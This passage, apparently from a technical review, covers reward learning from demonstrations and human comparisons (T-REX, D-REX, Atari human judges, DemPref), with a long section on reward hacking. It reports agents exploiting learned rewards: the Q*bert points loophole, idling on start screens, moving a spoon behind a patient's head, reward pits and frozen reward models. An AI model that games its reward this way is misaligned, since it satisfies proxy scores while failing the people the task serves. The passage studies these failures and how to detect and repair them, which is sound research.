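1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run that policy at several noise levels, replacing between 2% and 100% of its actions with random ones in Atari.
3. Rank runs with less noise above runs with more.
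4. Train a reward model on the ranking, then a policy on the reward.

D-REX assumes that the policy it copies from demonstrations beats random play and that adding more noise makes the policy worse. Scores mostly fell as noise rose, but the policy with no noise often got stuck, for example by never launching a new ball in Breakout, so the Atari ranking had to start at 2% noise. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that the assumption may also fail in more complex domains. D-REX is still a standard baseline, including for *SPLASH!* (2025), a method for long adversarial tasks.

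D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The table lists the main cases in which either method fell short of it.

| Method and source of the ranking | Task | Learned policy | Best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX, true scores | Hero | 0 | 13,235 |
| T-REX, true scores | Ant, a simulated walker (distance) | 7.3 | 54.6 |
| T-REX, true scores of human players | Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,600 |
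| T-REX, true scores of human players | Ms. Pac-Man | 551 | 1,360 |
| T-REX, crowdworkers' judgments | Enduro | 0.03 | 84 |
| D-REX, noise levels | Pong | −9.5 | 14 |

According to the T-REX paper, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man all involve mazes and several competing objectives. In Enduro, the ranking was at fault. Crowdworkers ordered only 59% of the pairs correctly, and T-REX scored almost nothing when trained on their ranking, compared with 587 points when trained on a correct one.

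T-REX learned from its Pong demonstrations to reward long games without a clear winner, though it still scored slightly higher than its best demonstration. D-REX did much worse on Pong. It scored below both a policy that copied its demonstrations, which averaged 8.6 points, and one trained with a reward of 1 for every step of play, which averaged −5.3.

In two other D-REX results, the rewards favored unintended behavior. D-REX scored 22,544 points on Q*bert, from demonstrations that scored at most 850, by exploiting a known loophole that gives nearly unlimited points. In early versions, some agents stayed on the start screen and collected a small reward for every moment they did nothing. The researchers fixed this by adding recordings of inactivity and ranking them last.

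Brown and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible total must exceed

mismatch + 2 × (largest reward error) / (1 − γ)

Mismatch measures how far the learned policy's behavior differs from the best policy's, and γ is the factor that discounts rewards at each later step. At γ = 0.99, the second term is 200 times the largest error. If that error is 0.01 per step, the shortfall must exceed 2 points even with no mismatch. The guarantee is therefore easier to obtain with a weak demonstrator than a strong one.

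### When the agent overtakes the demonstrator

Some kinds of automatic label, if correct at the start, stay correct as the agent improves. The Atari labels do because they refer only to early play, and Metz and colleagues' labels do because they refer only to random behavior. T-REX and D-REX rankings also stay correct. However, the reward model can fail to extrapolate to behavior that none of the labels cover. *Imitating the Imperfect* raises this problem for T-REX and D-REX, whose frozen rewards may be applied to situations absent from the demonstrations.

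LEOPARD keeps adding labels that rank the current agent below the demonstrations, and some of the new labels are false once the agent beats the weakest demonstration. With the Breakout recordings, an agent scoring 50 would be better than the 17-point episode and worse than the 79-point one, but LEOPARD would rank it below both. As the agent improved further, LEOPARD would add more false labels.

The human comparisons cannot directly correct this. In both LEOPARD and the Atari protocol, the standard comparisons are between two pieces of agent behavior, so the judge cannot report that the agent has overtaken a demonstration. Having the judge compare some demonstrations with agent behavior would reveal when that happens. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the related concern that two objectives may conflict in AILP, which trains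 one reward model both to separate demonstrations from agent behavior and to fit comparisons.

*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the demonstration is always better. Its method scores how far a robot has advanced through the stages of a demonstration, in order, and prefers the clip in which that score rises more. For example, it would prefer an agent clip that goes from 0.30 to 0.45 over a demonstration clip that goes from 0.80 to 0.81. The method discards pairs whose gains are too close and trains the policy on the remaining labels without a separate reward model.

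This avoids preferring a demonstration clip in which little happens, but the demonstrations still define progress. Luu and colleagues warn that scoring against a single demonstration may penalize a robot that succeeds in another valid way, so they score each clip against several demonstrations and keep the highest result. That works only if at least one demonstration shows that alternative. None of the nine Breakout episodes included a tunnel, so comparing an agent with all nine would give it little credit for digging one.

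## Human judges who rewarded something other than the game score

In most of the Atari runs, a synthetic annotator judged the clips by the game score. Ibarz and colleagues also ran the combined setup, without automatic labels, with human judges. The judges were contractors who had no experience in reinforcement learning and were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. Compared with agents trained using the synthetic annotator, theirs performed similarly in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

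Part of the gap may come from the timing of the human labels. The contractors labeled clips about every six hours, during which the agent completed about 12 training cycles, or 1.2 million steps. Synthetic answers arrived after every cycle. An agent with human judges could therefore pursue a faulty reward for much longer before anyone corrected it. The analysis of the reward models was also uneven, because the researchers had only one human-labeled run per game and compared it with the best of three synthetic runs, which had automatic labels as well.

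### Labeling mistakes and different goals

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a low score:

1. The reward model fails to fit the labels.
2. The agent fails to maximize the learned reward.
3. The judge labels some pairs by mistake.
4. The judge's goal differs from the game score.

A synthetic annotator's labels are based on the true game score, so they contain no mistakes and reflect no other goal. In most games, a reward model trained on these labels followed the true score reasonably well, so it could learn the score. If a reward model trained on human labels does much worse in those games, the likely causes are labeling mistakes or a different goal.

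The researchers tested the effect of mistakes alone by making the synthetic annotator give wrong answers at several rates. The contractors' mistake rates were between 5% and 10%. Errors at that level had little effect in most games but significantly lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes are therefore a partial explanation there and a weak one in Breakout and Pong.

The reward model's 10% allowance for random answers covers an error rate of only about 5%, because half of random answers would be right by luck. The contractors' error rate was at or above that level.

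Sparse rewards probably make Montezuma's Revenge more sensitive to judges who pick a winner when neither clip earned more points. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 pairs differ in points, and a judge wrongly picks a winner in 5% of the other 950. The training data would then contain about 48 false winners and 50 real ones. In a game where 500 pairs differ in points, the same error rate would add only 25 false winners to 500 real ones.

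The test is less informative about consistent bias. Random errors go in both directions and partly cancel, but a judge who always prefers the safer clip skews the reward in one direction. Mistakes are also hard to count without knowing what the judge wanted, because comparing choices with the game score doesn't distinguish a deliberate preference for survival from a slip.

### Montezuma's Revenge: a penalty for dying

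In Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses rooms full of hazards to collect keys and treasure. The contractors marked down clips in which the agent died, although dying does not reduce the score, and the agent became passive.

When neither clip contains points, the synthetic annotator labels them a tie, but a person who sees the character die in one clip will probably choose the other. The reward model then learns to give low rewards around hazards, which the player must get past to score points in this game.

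For example, suppose the learned reward is 1 for reaching a key and −1 for dying, and the agent reaches the key in one attempt out of five and dies in the rest. An attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the agent does better by standing still. Dying doesn't lower the game score, so if the key earns 100 points in the game, the same attempt earns 20 points on average.

The synthetic annotator penalized the end of a game in every game except Pong. But the player in Montezuma's Revenge has several lives, so most deaths do not end the game.

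It is unclear whether the judges disagreed with the demonstrator. The demonstrator, who averaged 33,220 points, also avoided dying, so both favored getting through a room alive. They may have differed over how much risk a key was worth, and a judge who sees only a short clip ending in a death can't tell what the attempt might have gained. The judges and the demonstrator did conflict if the judges preferred a motionless character to one that died trying, but if the judges only meant that the death was a bad moment, the learned reward misrepresented their preferences. In either case, the demonstrations did little to prevent the failure, because imitation alone did so badly in this game.

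### Pong and Breakout: hits instead of points

In Pong and Breakout, the contractors prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. This is sensible when nobody scores in a clip, since a player who cannot return the ball cannot win.

Ibarz and colleagues report that in Pong, the human-labeled rewards sometimes made it worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for a hit and −0.5 for a missed ball. Dropping a ball and then hitting the easy one that follows earns a total of 0.5, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely. In Pong's own scoring, each dropped ball gives the opponent a point.

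In Breakout, a reward for hitting the ball probably also discourages tunneling, which breaks many bricks with few hits. The demonstrations contained no tunnels, so they could not correct this.

The Breakout judges may have been following instructions. The contractors' instructions were modeled on those from earlier Atari experiments with comparisons. In those experiments, the Breakout guide listed hitting the ball with the paddle first and breaking blocks second. The Pong guide mentioned only getting the ball past the opponent and keeping it from going past one's own paddle. If the contractors saw the same guides, those who favored hits departed from the instructions in Pong but not in Breakout.

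Neither game shows a clear conflict between the judges and the demonstrator. The Pong demonstrator played badly, but presumably both the demonstrator and the judges wanted the player to win. The Pong agent also improved significantly with more human comparisons, which should have reinforced the wrong goal if the judges had truly valued hits above points.

### Exploration and reward pits

In games that require exploration, people can encourage a promising move long before it earns points. The contractors' labels favored clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. But the resulting rewards contained what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behavior.

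For example, an agent might be ten steps from a ladder, with a key just beyond it. Judges prefer clips in which the agent heads for the ladder, and the reward model learns to give 1 for each step toward it and 0 for each step back. With the Atari agents' discount factor of 0.99 per step, walking straight to the ladder is worth about 9.6, while stepping forward and back forever is worth about 50. The direct route would be better only if the key's reward were more than about 45.

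If each step back carried a penalty of 1, the pacing would be worth only about 0.5. The reward model can learn that penalty only from comparisons that include clips of an agent turning back, and judges may not see such clips until the agent has already started pacing.

Old labels can make a reward pit last longer. The program keeps every comparison, and because the labeling rate falls during training, about half of the 6,800 labels come from the first fifth of the run. Early in training, annotators may be right to encourage any movement around the first room, but those labels still influence the reward later, when the agent should leave the room.

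Ibarz and colleagues cite *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) for the claim that people are bad at shaping rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the learner. They note that treating human feedback as a reward often creates "positive reward cycles", such as the pacing in the example, and argue that people use feedback to comment on how the learner is behaving.

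MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well in its first two attempts, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been acceptable and −10.8 if it had been good. The same step therefore earned praise or punishment depending on what people expected of the learner. Comparisons should reduce this effect, since a judge applies the same expectations to both clips, but the experiment did not test this.

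Shaping sometimes works, and Ibarz and colleagues think it probably explains the better result with human judges in Beamrider. In the earlier Atari experiments, judges of Enduro rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, and their agents outperformed agents trained with the same algorithm on the true score. Random exploration rarely gets a car past another, so the score alone provided almost no guidance, and the judges' rewards helped fill that gap.

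### Seaquest: agreement on the goal, but not enough information

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before its air runs out. The agents did not learn to surface in any setup, including those with a synthetic annotator, so the human judges' goals cannot be the main cause of this failure. Demonstrations did not help, although the demonstrator played far better than the agents.

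Ibarz and colleagues give two reasons why the agent stays underwater until it runs out of air. First, the program hides the end of each game from the agent, so play looks like one continuous episode in which running out of air brings a small penalty and then a new game. Second, staying underwater gives the agent more time to shoot enemies, and the reward from those shots offsets the penalty.

As in Private Eye, comparisons don't convey the size of rewards. If a shot earns 20 points and bringing a full load of divers to the surface earns 500, a comparison shows that the rescue is better, but not that it is worth 25 times as much.

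In this game, the demonstrations and comparisons reflected the same goal, since the demonstrator played for a high score and the synthetic annotator based its answers on that score. A more careful judge would not have supplied the missing reward sizes or restored the end of the game.

### Later evidence on judges who teach

Researchers now commonly accept that human feedback is not a task reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this recognition as the central theoretical contribution of work on interactive shaping.

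For comparisons, the best evidence comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people the exact reward in a grid game and then asked them to compare short paths. The usual Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people prefer the path with the larger total reward. An alternative is that they prefer the path with less regret, meaning the amount by which its decisions fall short of the best possible ones:

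regret = best total available at the start − (reward collected + best total still available at the end)

For example, a car loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 at a goal ten moves away, so its best total is 40. In one clip, the car makes three moves toward the goal, for a reward of −3 and a regret of 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0. In another, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a reward of −1 and a regret of 40 − (−1 + 37) = 4. The second clip is better by total reward but worse by regret.

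When people had no special training, their choices fitted regret better than total reward. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted their choices slightly but significantly toward total reward, with nine people in each group. The reward learned from those answers led to near-optimal behavior more often. The Atari contractors were similarly asked to judge only visible outcomes, but they shaped the reward anyway.

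In another experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, training people to judge by total reward made their judgments follow it more closely, but the reward learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the limits of what total-reward comparisons can identify. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) had proved that, with unlimited labels, learning from regret identifies the best policies, while learning from total reward is not guaranteed to.

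*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a learner that assumes judges compare total reward when they actually compare regret. The learned function then measures how good each decision is, but the agent uses it as a reward. If that function were exact, the best actions would score 0 and all others less, so pacing in front of a ladder would score lower than climbing it. Judging by regret therefore creates a reward pit only if the labels also contain errors or leave out comparisons, such as the one that would penalize turning back.

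People may also change their answers because they know they are training a machine. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants accepted or rejected proposals for splitting money. Those who knew they were training an AI rejected unfair offers, although accepting would have earned them more. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI continued to behave differently when they repeated the task without training one. Splitting money is very different from judging Atari clips, but these experiments show people using their answers to teach a norm.

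A judge who disagrees with a written reward is not necessarily wrong. The game score determines which behavior is better in Atari, but graceful flight has no such standard. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), the person who wrote the reward function compared 1,000 pairs of simulated drone maneuvers and agreed with the function on only 60.7% of pairs, excluding ties. The policy trained on that person's choices still flew continuous loops on a real drone. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's total reward, but in some comparisons most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy.

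Using human judges sometimes lowers performance only slightly, even when performance is measured by a known reward. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with scripted ones. The largest drop, from 108.1 with scripted labels to 90.8 with human ones, was on one set of recordings of a simulated two-legged walker. The gap may have stayed small because the judges labeled existing recordings and so could not steer an agent while it learned.

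In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) let people teach openly by choosing which pairs to show the learner. An Atari judge with this option could have paired an agent leaving a room with one pacing inside it. In simulation, a teacher who knew the learner's exact beliefs needed about half as many rounds as a learner choosing its own questions. Much of that advantage disappeared when four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons.

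The learner showed teachers a pair of behaviors chosen to correct their understanding of what it had already learned. In a study with 101 people, these messages brought the learner's final reward closer to the true one than either no message or a plain summary of its beliefs. The messages also led to more improvement from participants' own teaching than no message did, but not more than the plain summary did. The study compared kinds of message, so it did not measure whether people who choose the pairs teach better than people who only answer questions.

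## Reward hacking and unstable training

A reward model can match its judges' choices on nearly every comparison and still produce a bad policy. In reward hacking, the policy gets a higher score from the reward model while doing worse at the intended task. This can happen even when the judges want the right thing and make no mistakes.

### How a policy leaves the data behind its reward

A simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon shows the process, in an experiment by Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. It went wrong in four steps:

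1. In most recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. For a spoon in front of the face, the two are the same.
2. The test comparisons came from similar attempts, so they did not expose the error. The reward model ranked 97.6% of them correctly.
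3. Reinforcement learning then looked for behavior with a higher score. If the score is minus the signed difference, a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth scores −10, a spoon at the mouth scores 0, and a spoon 10 cm behind it scores +10.
4. The policy moved the spoon toward the back of the head, where the reward model had almost no data and its scores were wrong.

Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks. They made recordings by mixing random actions into an expert policy's behavior, and a synthetic annotator compared 52,326 pairs of recordings per task. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with three runs of each.

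| Task | Test comparisons ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm's tip to a target) | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy, so weak policy training did not cause the failures. In Reacher, the learned reward was 45.0 for an arm that folded up and spun, and 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. Fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the spinning arm took that correlation to an extreme.

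Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed helped a great deal in Reacher. It did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. In a separate Feeding test, hiding the food from the reward model cut success from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food.

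Test accuracy was a poor indicator of policy quality. With two kinds of simulated judging error, it was at least as high as with perfect answers, but the resulting policies were far worse. *ReCouPLe*, a method from *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), significantly reduced this kind of confusion by attaching a stated reason to each comparison.

### Why a good demonstrated start does not prevent it

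A policy that starts from demonstrations behaves sensibly at first, but every later update that follows the learned reward can carry it away from them. An obvious remedy is to penalize the policy for moving far from its starting behavior. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a known formula to explain why failures can still grow. Under such a penalty, the best policy changes how often each outcome occurs as follows:

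new share = old share × (average of exp(k × reward) for that outcome) / (average of exp(k × reward) for all attempts)

The number k grows as the penalty weakens. When k is small, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all attempts. A failure can therefore become more common even if the reward model scores it below success, as long as it scores better than most of what the starting policy does.

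Luo and colleagues tested this with a policy from supervised training, and the policy's task was to open the middle drawer of several. It succeeded in 17% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14%. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. If every attempt scored its group's average, successes would rise to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures to about 23% at k = 2.

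The next table gives the rates measured after fine-tuning in simulation and when the policies ran on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per row.

| Reward used for fine-tuning | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
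| Robometer on re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The success rate rose under Robometer, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem. The usual accuracy check would not have revealed it either. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but it outscored a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure was high because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognize.

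In another setup, where the policy chose among 24 fixed noise sequences, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and success fell as optimization grew stronger. RoboReward also increased both success and wrong-drawer failures on the drawer task. *Robometer* had already criticized RoboReward for rewarding the handling of wrong objects.

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so engineers can apply it before training. They score 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a full training run, and check whether wrong-object failures outscore the attempts they would replace. The predictions held in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and seven of the predictions were made in advance. In a cube-stacking task, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in the flagged arrangement and eliminated them in the other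 two.

The fix in the last row of the table returns every object not mentioned in the instruction to its original position, renders the images again and scores the new images. It needs no labels, but it needs a simulator during training.

Further training on a learned reward can also make a policy that started from demonstrations worse. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, began with a robot policy fine-tuned on 40 demonstrations. On LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated tasks, further training on Robometer's reward lowered success by 13.8 percentage points, while training on a reward model fitted to the policy's own successes and failures raised it by 10.8 points. Wu and colleagues link the drop to Robometer's weaker scoring of failed attempts. They did not show that the policy exploited a loophole in the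 reward, and an uninformative reward could also have lowered success.

### The frozen reward model in Atari

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens when the comparisons stop. In each game, they froze the reward model from the best run with the full schedule and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

A new agent trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning, even though a finished model should be easier to learn from than one that starts with almost no information. The new agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

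Ibarz and colleagues attribute these loopholes partly to timing. Their reward models tracked the game score closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25 steps, the length of one clip. For example, a model might give its reward a few steps before the agent picks up a key. Nearly every clip that contains the early reward also contains the key, so the model still ranks the clips correctly. An agent can then collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away, without ever picking it up.

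The original agents had trained successfully while the same reward model was being built. One likely reason is that the model's errors kept changing during that run, so the agent couldn't exploit any one of them for long. The comparisons also covered only one agent's behavior, and a new agent can behave differently and reach errors that the first never encountered. Freezing the model partway through a run and continuing with the same agent would show how much each factor matters, but the experiment froze the model and introduced a new agent at the same time.

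### Repairing loopholes with new comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues replied that they found persistent reward hacking only when feedback had stopped. If comparisons continue, an annotator can mark down an exploit once it appears often enough in the agent's play, and the reward model learns to score it lower. Their Atari results support this, but even with continued comparisons, scores sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

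The labeling schedule also limits how quickly new labels can correct an exploit. Near the end of the full schedule, the annotator judges only about five pairs per 100,000 steps of play. If an exploit takes up 5% of play, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten clips in five random pairs will show it.

Continuing to collect comparisons has had mixed results outside Atari. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used simulations of highway traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing, and a small grid game, each with a flawed hand-written reward. For example, the traffic reward measured average speed, so the automated cars blocked an on-ramp to keep other vehicles off the highway.

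A synthetic annotator compared full attempts in repeated rounds. In every simulation except insulin dosing, methods that learned a reward from scratch or corrected the flawed reward in standard ways oscillated or got worse as comparisons accumulated. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the policy.

The paper's own method, PBRR, was more stable and finished level with or ahead of every alternative. An annotator compares attempts by the current policy with attempts by a reference policy, which imitates recorded behavior in three of the four simulations. When the annotator disagrees with the flawed reward's ranking, PBRR mainly lowers the reward of the worse attempt. Demonstrations therefore give the annotator something to compare with an exploit. Using the reference policy only to restrain training on the flawed reward worked less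 well.

Training for longer on a fixed reward can still hurt performance after PBRR has repaired that reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually fell in the insulin simulation.

On real robots, Wu and colleagues alternated between training a policy and updating its reward model on new attempts. The success rate was 8 to 12 percentage points higher than with a fixed reward model trained on the same accumulated data. Training with the fixed model still improved the starting policy, so freezing a reward does not always cause a collapse. The feedback was a success or failure label for each attempt, and comparisons might not correct the reward as efficiently.

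### Detecting exploits through uncertainty

Most reward models give one score to any behavior, however little it resembles their training data. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, kept a large collection of possible rewards instead. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses the same 12 ranked demonstrations per Atari game as T-REX. It has three steps:

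1. A neural network learns to summarize each game screen in 64 features.
2. The program draws 200,000 sets of weights for those features, favoring sets that make the rankings probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
3. It scores a policy under every set of weights and reports the average and the 5th percentile. A very low 5th percentile means that some plausible rewards rate the policy badly.

Brown and colleagues built a test policy for Beamrider that does nothing. The game then runs until the emulator stops it after 99,994 steps, so a small predicted reward per step adds up to a large total. This policy scored no points but had an average predicted reward of 102.5. The best of four ordinary agents scored 2,587 points but had a predicted reward of only 57.6. The ordinary agent ranked higher at the 5th percentile of predicted reward, with 31.5 compared with −1,557 for the policy that does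 nothing.

In Breakout, the same check raised a false alarm. An agent that averaged 401 points had a 5th percentile of −370. A policy that never released the ball had a 5th percentile of 1.0, slightly above that of the weakest ordinary agent. The best demonstration scored only 32 points, so the rankings contained no evidence about play at the 401-point agent's level.

Brown and colleagues fixed the problem by adding two rankings, which placed one game by the strong agent above all the demonstrations and one game by the idle policy below them. The 5th percentiles changed to 289 and −13.5, respectively. Uncertainty can be used to pick out unfamiliar behavior for a judge to review, but the Breakout case shows that it cannot be used to distinguish an exploit from an improvement. The researchers also designed the idle policies themselves, so these tests do not show how well the method catches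 exploits that emerge during training.

### Instability without a loophole

Training can also fail even when the policy has found no flaw in the reward to exploit. One cause is the scale of the learned reward, which comparisons do little to determine. If an annotator always picks the better clip, widening the reward gap between the two clips always improves the fit, so the scale depends on how long the reward model trains and how strongly it is regularized.

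The scale of the learned reward also affects the balance between demonstrations and comparisons. The imitation loss in the Atari agents has a fixed margin, so it matters less as the learned reward gets larger. Ibarz and colleagues chose their scale by trial and error. They also tried learning methods that predict a distribution of future rewards instead of an average, which should be less sensitive to scale, but could not get them to train stably.

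Training also became unstable when Ibarz and colleagues let the policy and the reward model share weights, or copied weights from the policy to the reward model. They tried this because both networks have to learn to interpret the same screens. They did not isolate the cause of the instability, but it may be partly that, with shared weights, a policy update can change the reward even without any new comparisons. Training the reward model on unlabeled screens in addition to the comparisons also made training less stable, and it barely reduced the number of comparisons needed.

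In a different kind of failure, a small visual mismatch between demonstrations and live play cut some Atari scores to zero. A network that can distinguish recordings from live play may learn the demonstrated actions only for the recordings. Game agents remain sensitive to small changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduced more than 200 variations of Atari games, including new colors and simpler rules, and found that agents often failed after changes that people handle easily.

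*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that robot reward models taking written instructions can give contradictory rewards to the same trajectory when the instruction is reworded. A policy trained with varied wording could then receive opposite signals for identical behavior.

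## Robots that start from demonstrations and refine with comparisons

The Atari agents trained on 50 million steps of play, but a person teaching a robot arm has time for only a few demonstrations and perhaps a few dozen comparisons. DemPref, the method that Palan and colleagues built for the Fetch arm, needs only about 30 minutes of a person's time because it learns a handful of weights instead of a neural network. Demonstrations provide an initial estimate of those weights, which comparisons then refine. In simulation, one demonstration sped up learning in every task, but on the Fetch arm three demonstrations did worse than one.

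### Two updates to one belief

The three measurements that make up the Fetch arm's reward, such as the gripper's average height, are called features. With Φ for the features and w for the weights, the reward is

R(trajectory) = w · Φ(trajectory) = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + w₃Φ₃

The program limits the weights, taken together as a vector, to a length of at most 1. Its belief b(w) says how probable each set of weights is, and at first all sets are equally probable. After n demonstrations, the belief becomes

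b(w) ∝ exp(β_D × w · (Φ(demonstration 1) + … + Φ(demonstration n)))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the program rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each time the person prefers a trajectory A to a trajectory B, the program multiplies the belief by the Bradley–Terry probability of that answer:

new b(w) ∝ old b(w) × exp(β_R × w · Φ(A)) / (exp(β_R × w · Φ(A)) + exp(β_R × w · Φ(B)))

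The two rationality coefficients, β_D and β_R, set how heavily the program weights each kind of feedback. In their 2022 extension of DemPref, Bıyık and colleagues usually set β_D to 0.02 and left β_R at 1, so demonstrations get little weight from the start.

The program also chooses which trajectories to compare. The 2019 version looks for the pair whose answer, whichever it turns out to be, should rule out the most of the current belief. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this rule has an absurd best solution: two identical trajectories, whose comparison teaches the program nothing. They replaced it with a rule that maximizes

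expected information = program's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

A pair of identical options scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A pair scores 1 bit if half of the probability is on reward functions under which the person is certain to choose A, and the other half is on ones under which they are certain to choose B. People who tried both kinds of question on two simulated tasks and on the Fetch arm found the new ones significantly easier.

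Both rules use the program's current belief to rate questions. If poor demonstrations have made that belief confident and wrong, the program will undervalue the comparisons that could expose the mistake.

### A missing term in the demonstration update

The standard formula for demonstrations divides by Z, the sum over every possible trajectory. Z depends on the weights, so a full update would be

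b(w) ∝ exp(β_D × w · (sum of demonstrated features)) / Z(w)ⁿ

Both DemPref papers leave Z out of this update. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) proves that the omission is harmless when Z is the same for every candidate reward, and warns that it otherwise causes errors in what the robot learns. Neither DemPref paper examines these errors, but the form they take in DemPref can be derived from its formula.

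Suppose the arm can take three routes, at heights 1, 2 and 3, and the person demonstrates the lowest. The two candidate rewards put weights of −1 and +1 on height, and β_D is 1.

| Update | Value for "low is better" | Value for "high is better" | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Z | 0.665 | 0.090 | 7.4 to 1 for low |
| Without Z | 0.368 | 2.718 | 7.4 to 1 for high |

Without Z, the program infers that the person likes height, because the demonstrated height was a positive number. If an engineer measures height from the middle route, putting the routes at −1, 0 and 1, both updates favor low by 7.4 to 1. The shortened update therefore depends on which height is set to zero. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which infers a designer's true goal from a flawed reward, describes the normalizing term as a safeguard against this kind of error, because with it a reward gains no advantage by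 raising the score of every trajectory.

A demonstration of the middle route, at height 2, should favor neither reward, and it favors neither when Z is included. Without Z, it gives odds of 55 to 1 for the high reward, and a second identical demonstration multiplies those odds by 55.

For small β_D, leaving out Z is roughly the same as not subtracting the features of an average trajectory from those of the demonstration. This does little harm if the features already average about zero. Otherwise, each new demonstration pushes the weights further toward the raw feature totals. With Z included, the update falls to zero once the weights predict the demonstrated features.

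How much this affected DemPref depends on how its programs measured and scaled the features. One demonstration helped in all three simulated tasks, so the error can't have dominated there. The term is also practical to approximate, as *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) did by replacing the sum over all trajectories with a sum over a random sample.

### Three demonstrations on Fetch Reach

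Palan and colleagues simulated three tasks: highway driving, spacecraft landing, and Fetch Reach, a version of the Fetch arm's task. They started the belief about the reward weights from zero, one or three demonstrations, then asked a synthetic annotator to make 25 comparisons. They ran each condition eight times and measured the average cosine similarity between the believed weights and the true ones, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

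With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, DemPref reached a similarity that took 30 comparisons without a demonstration in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in Fetch Reach. (The first two figures exceed the 25 comparisons planned for each run, so they may come from longer runs or from extrapolation.)

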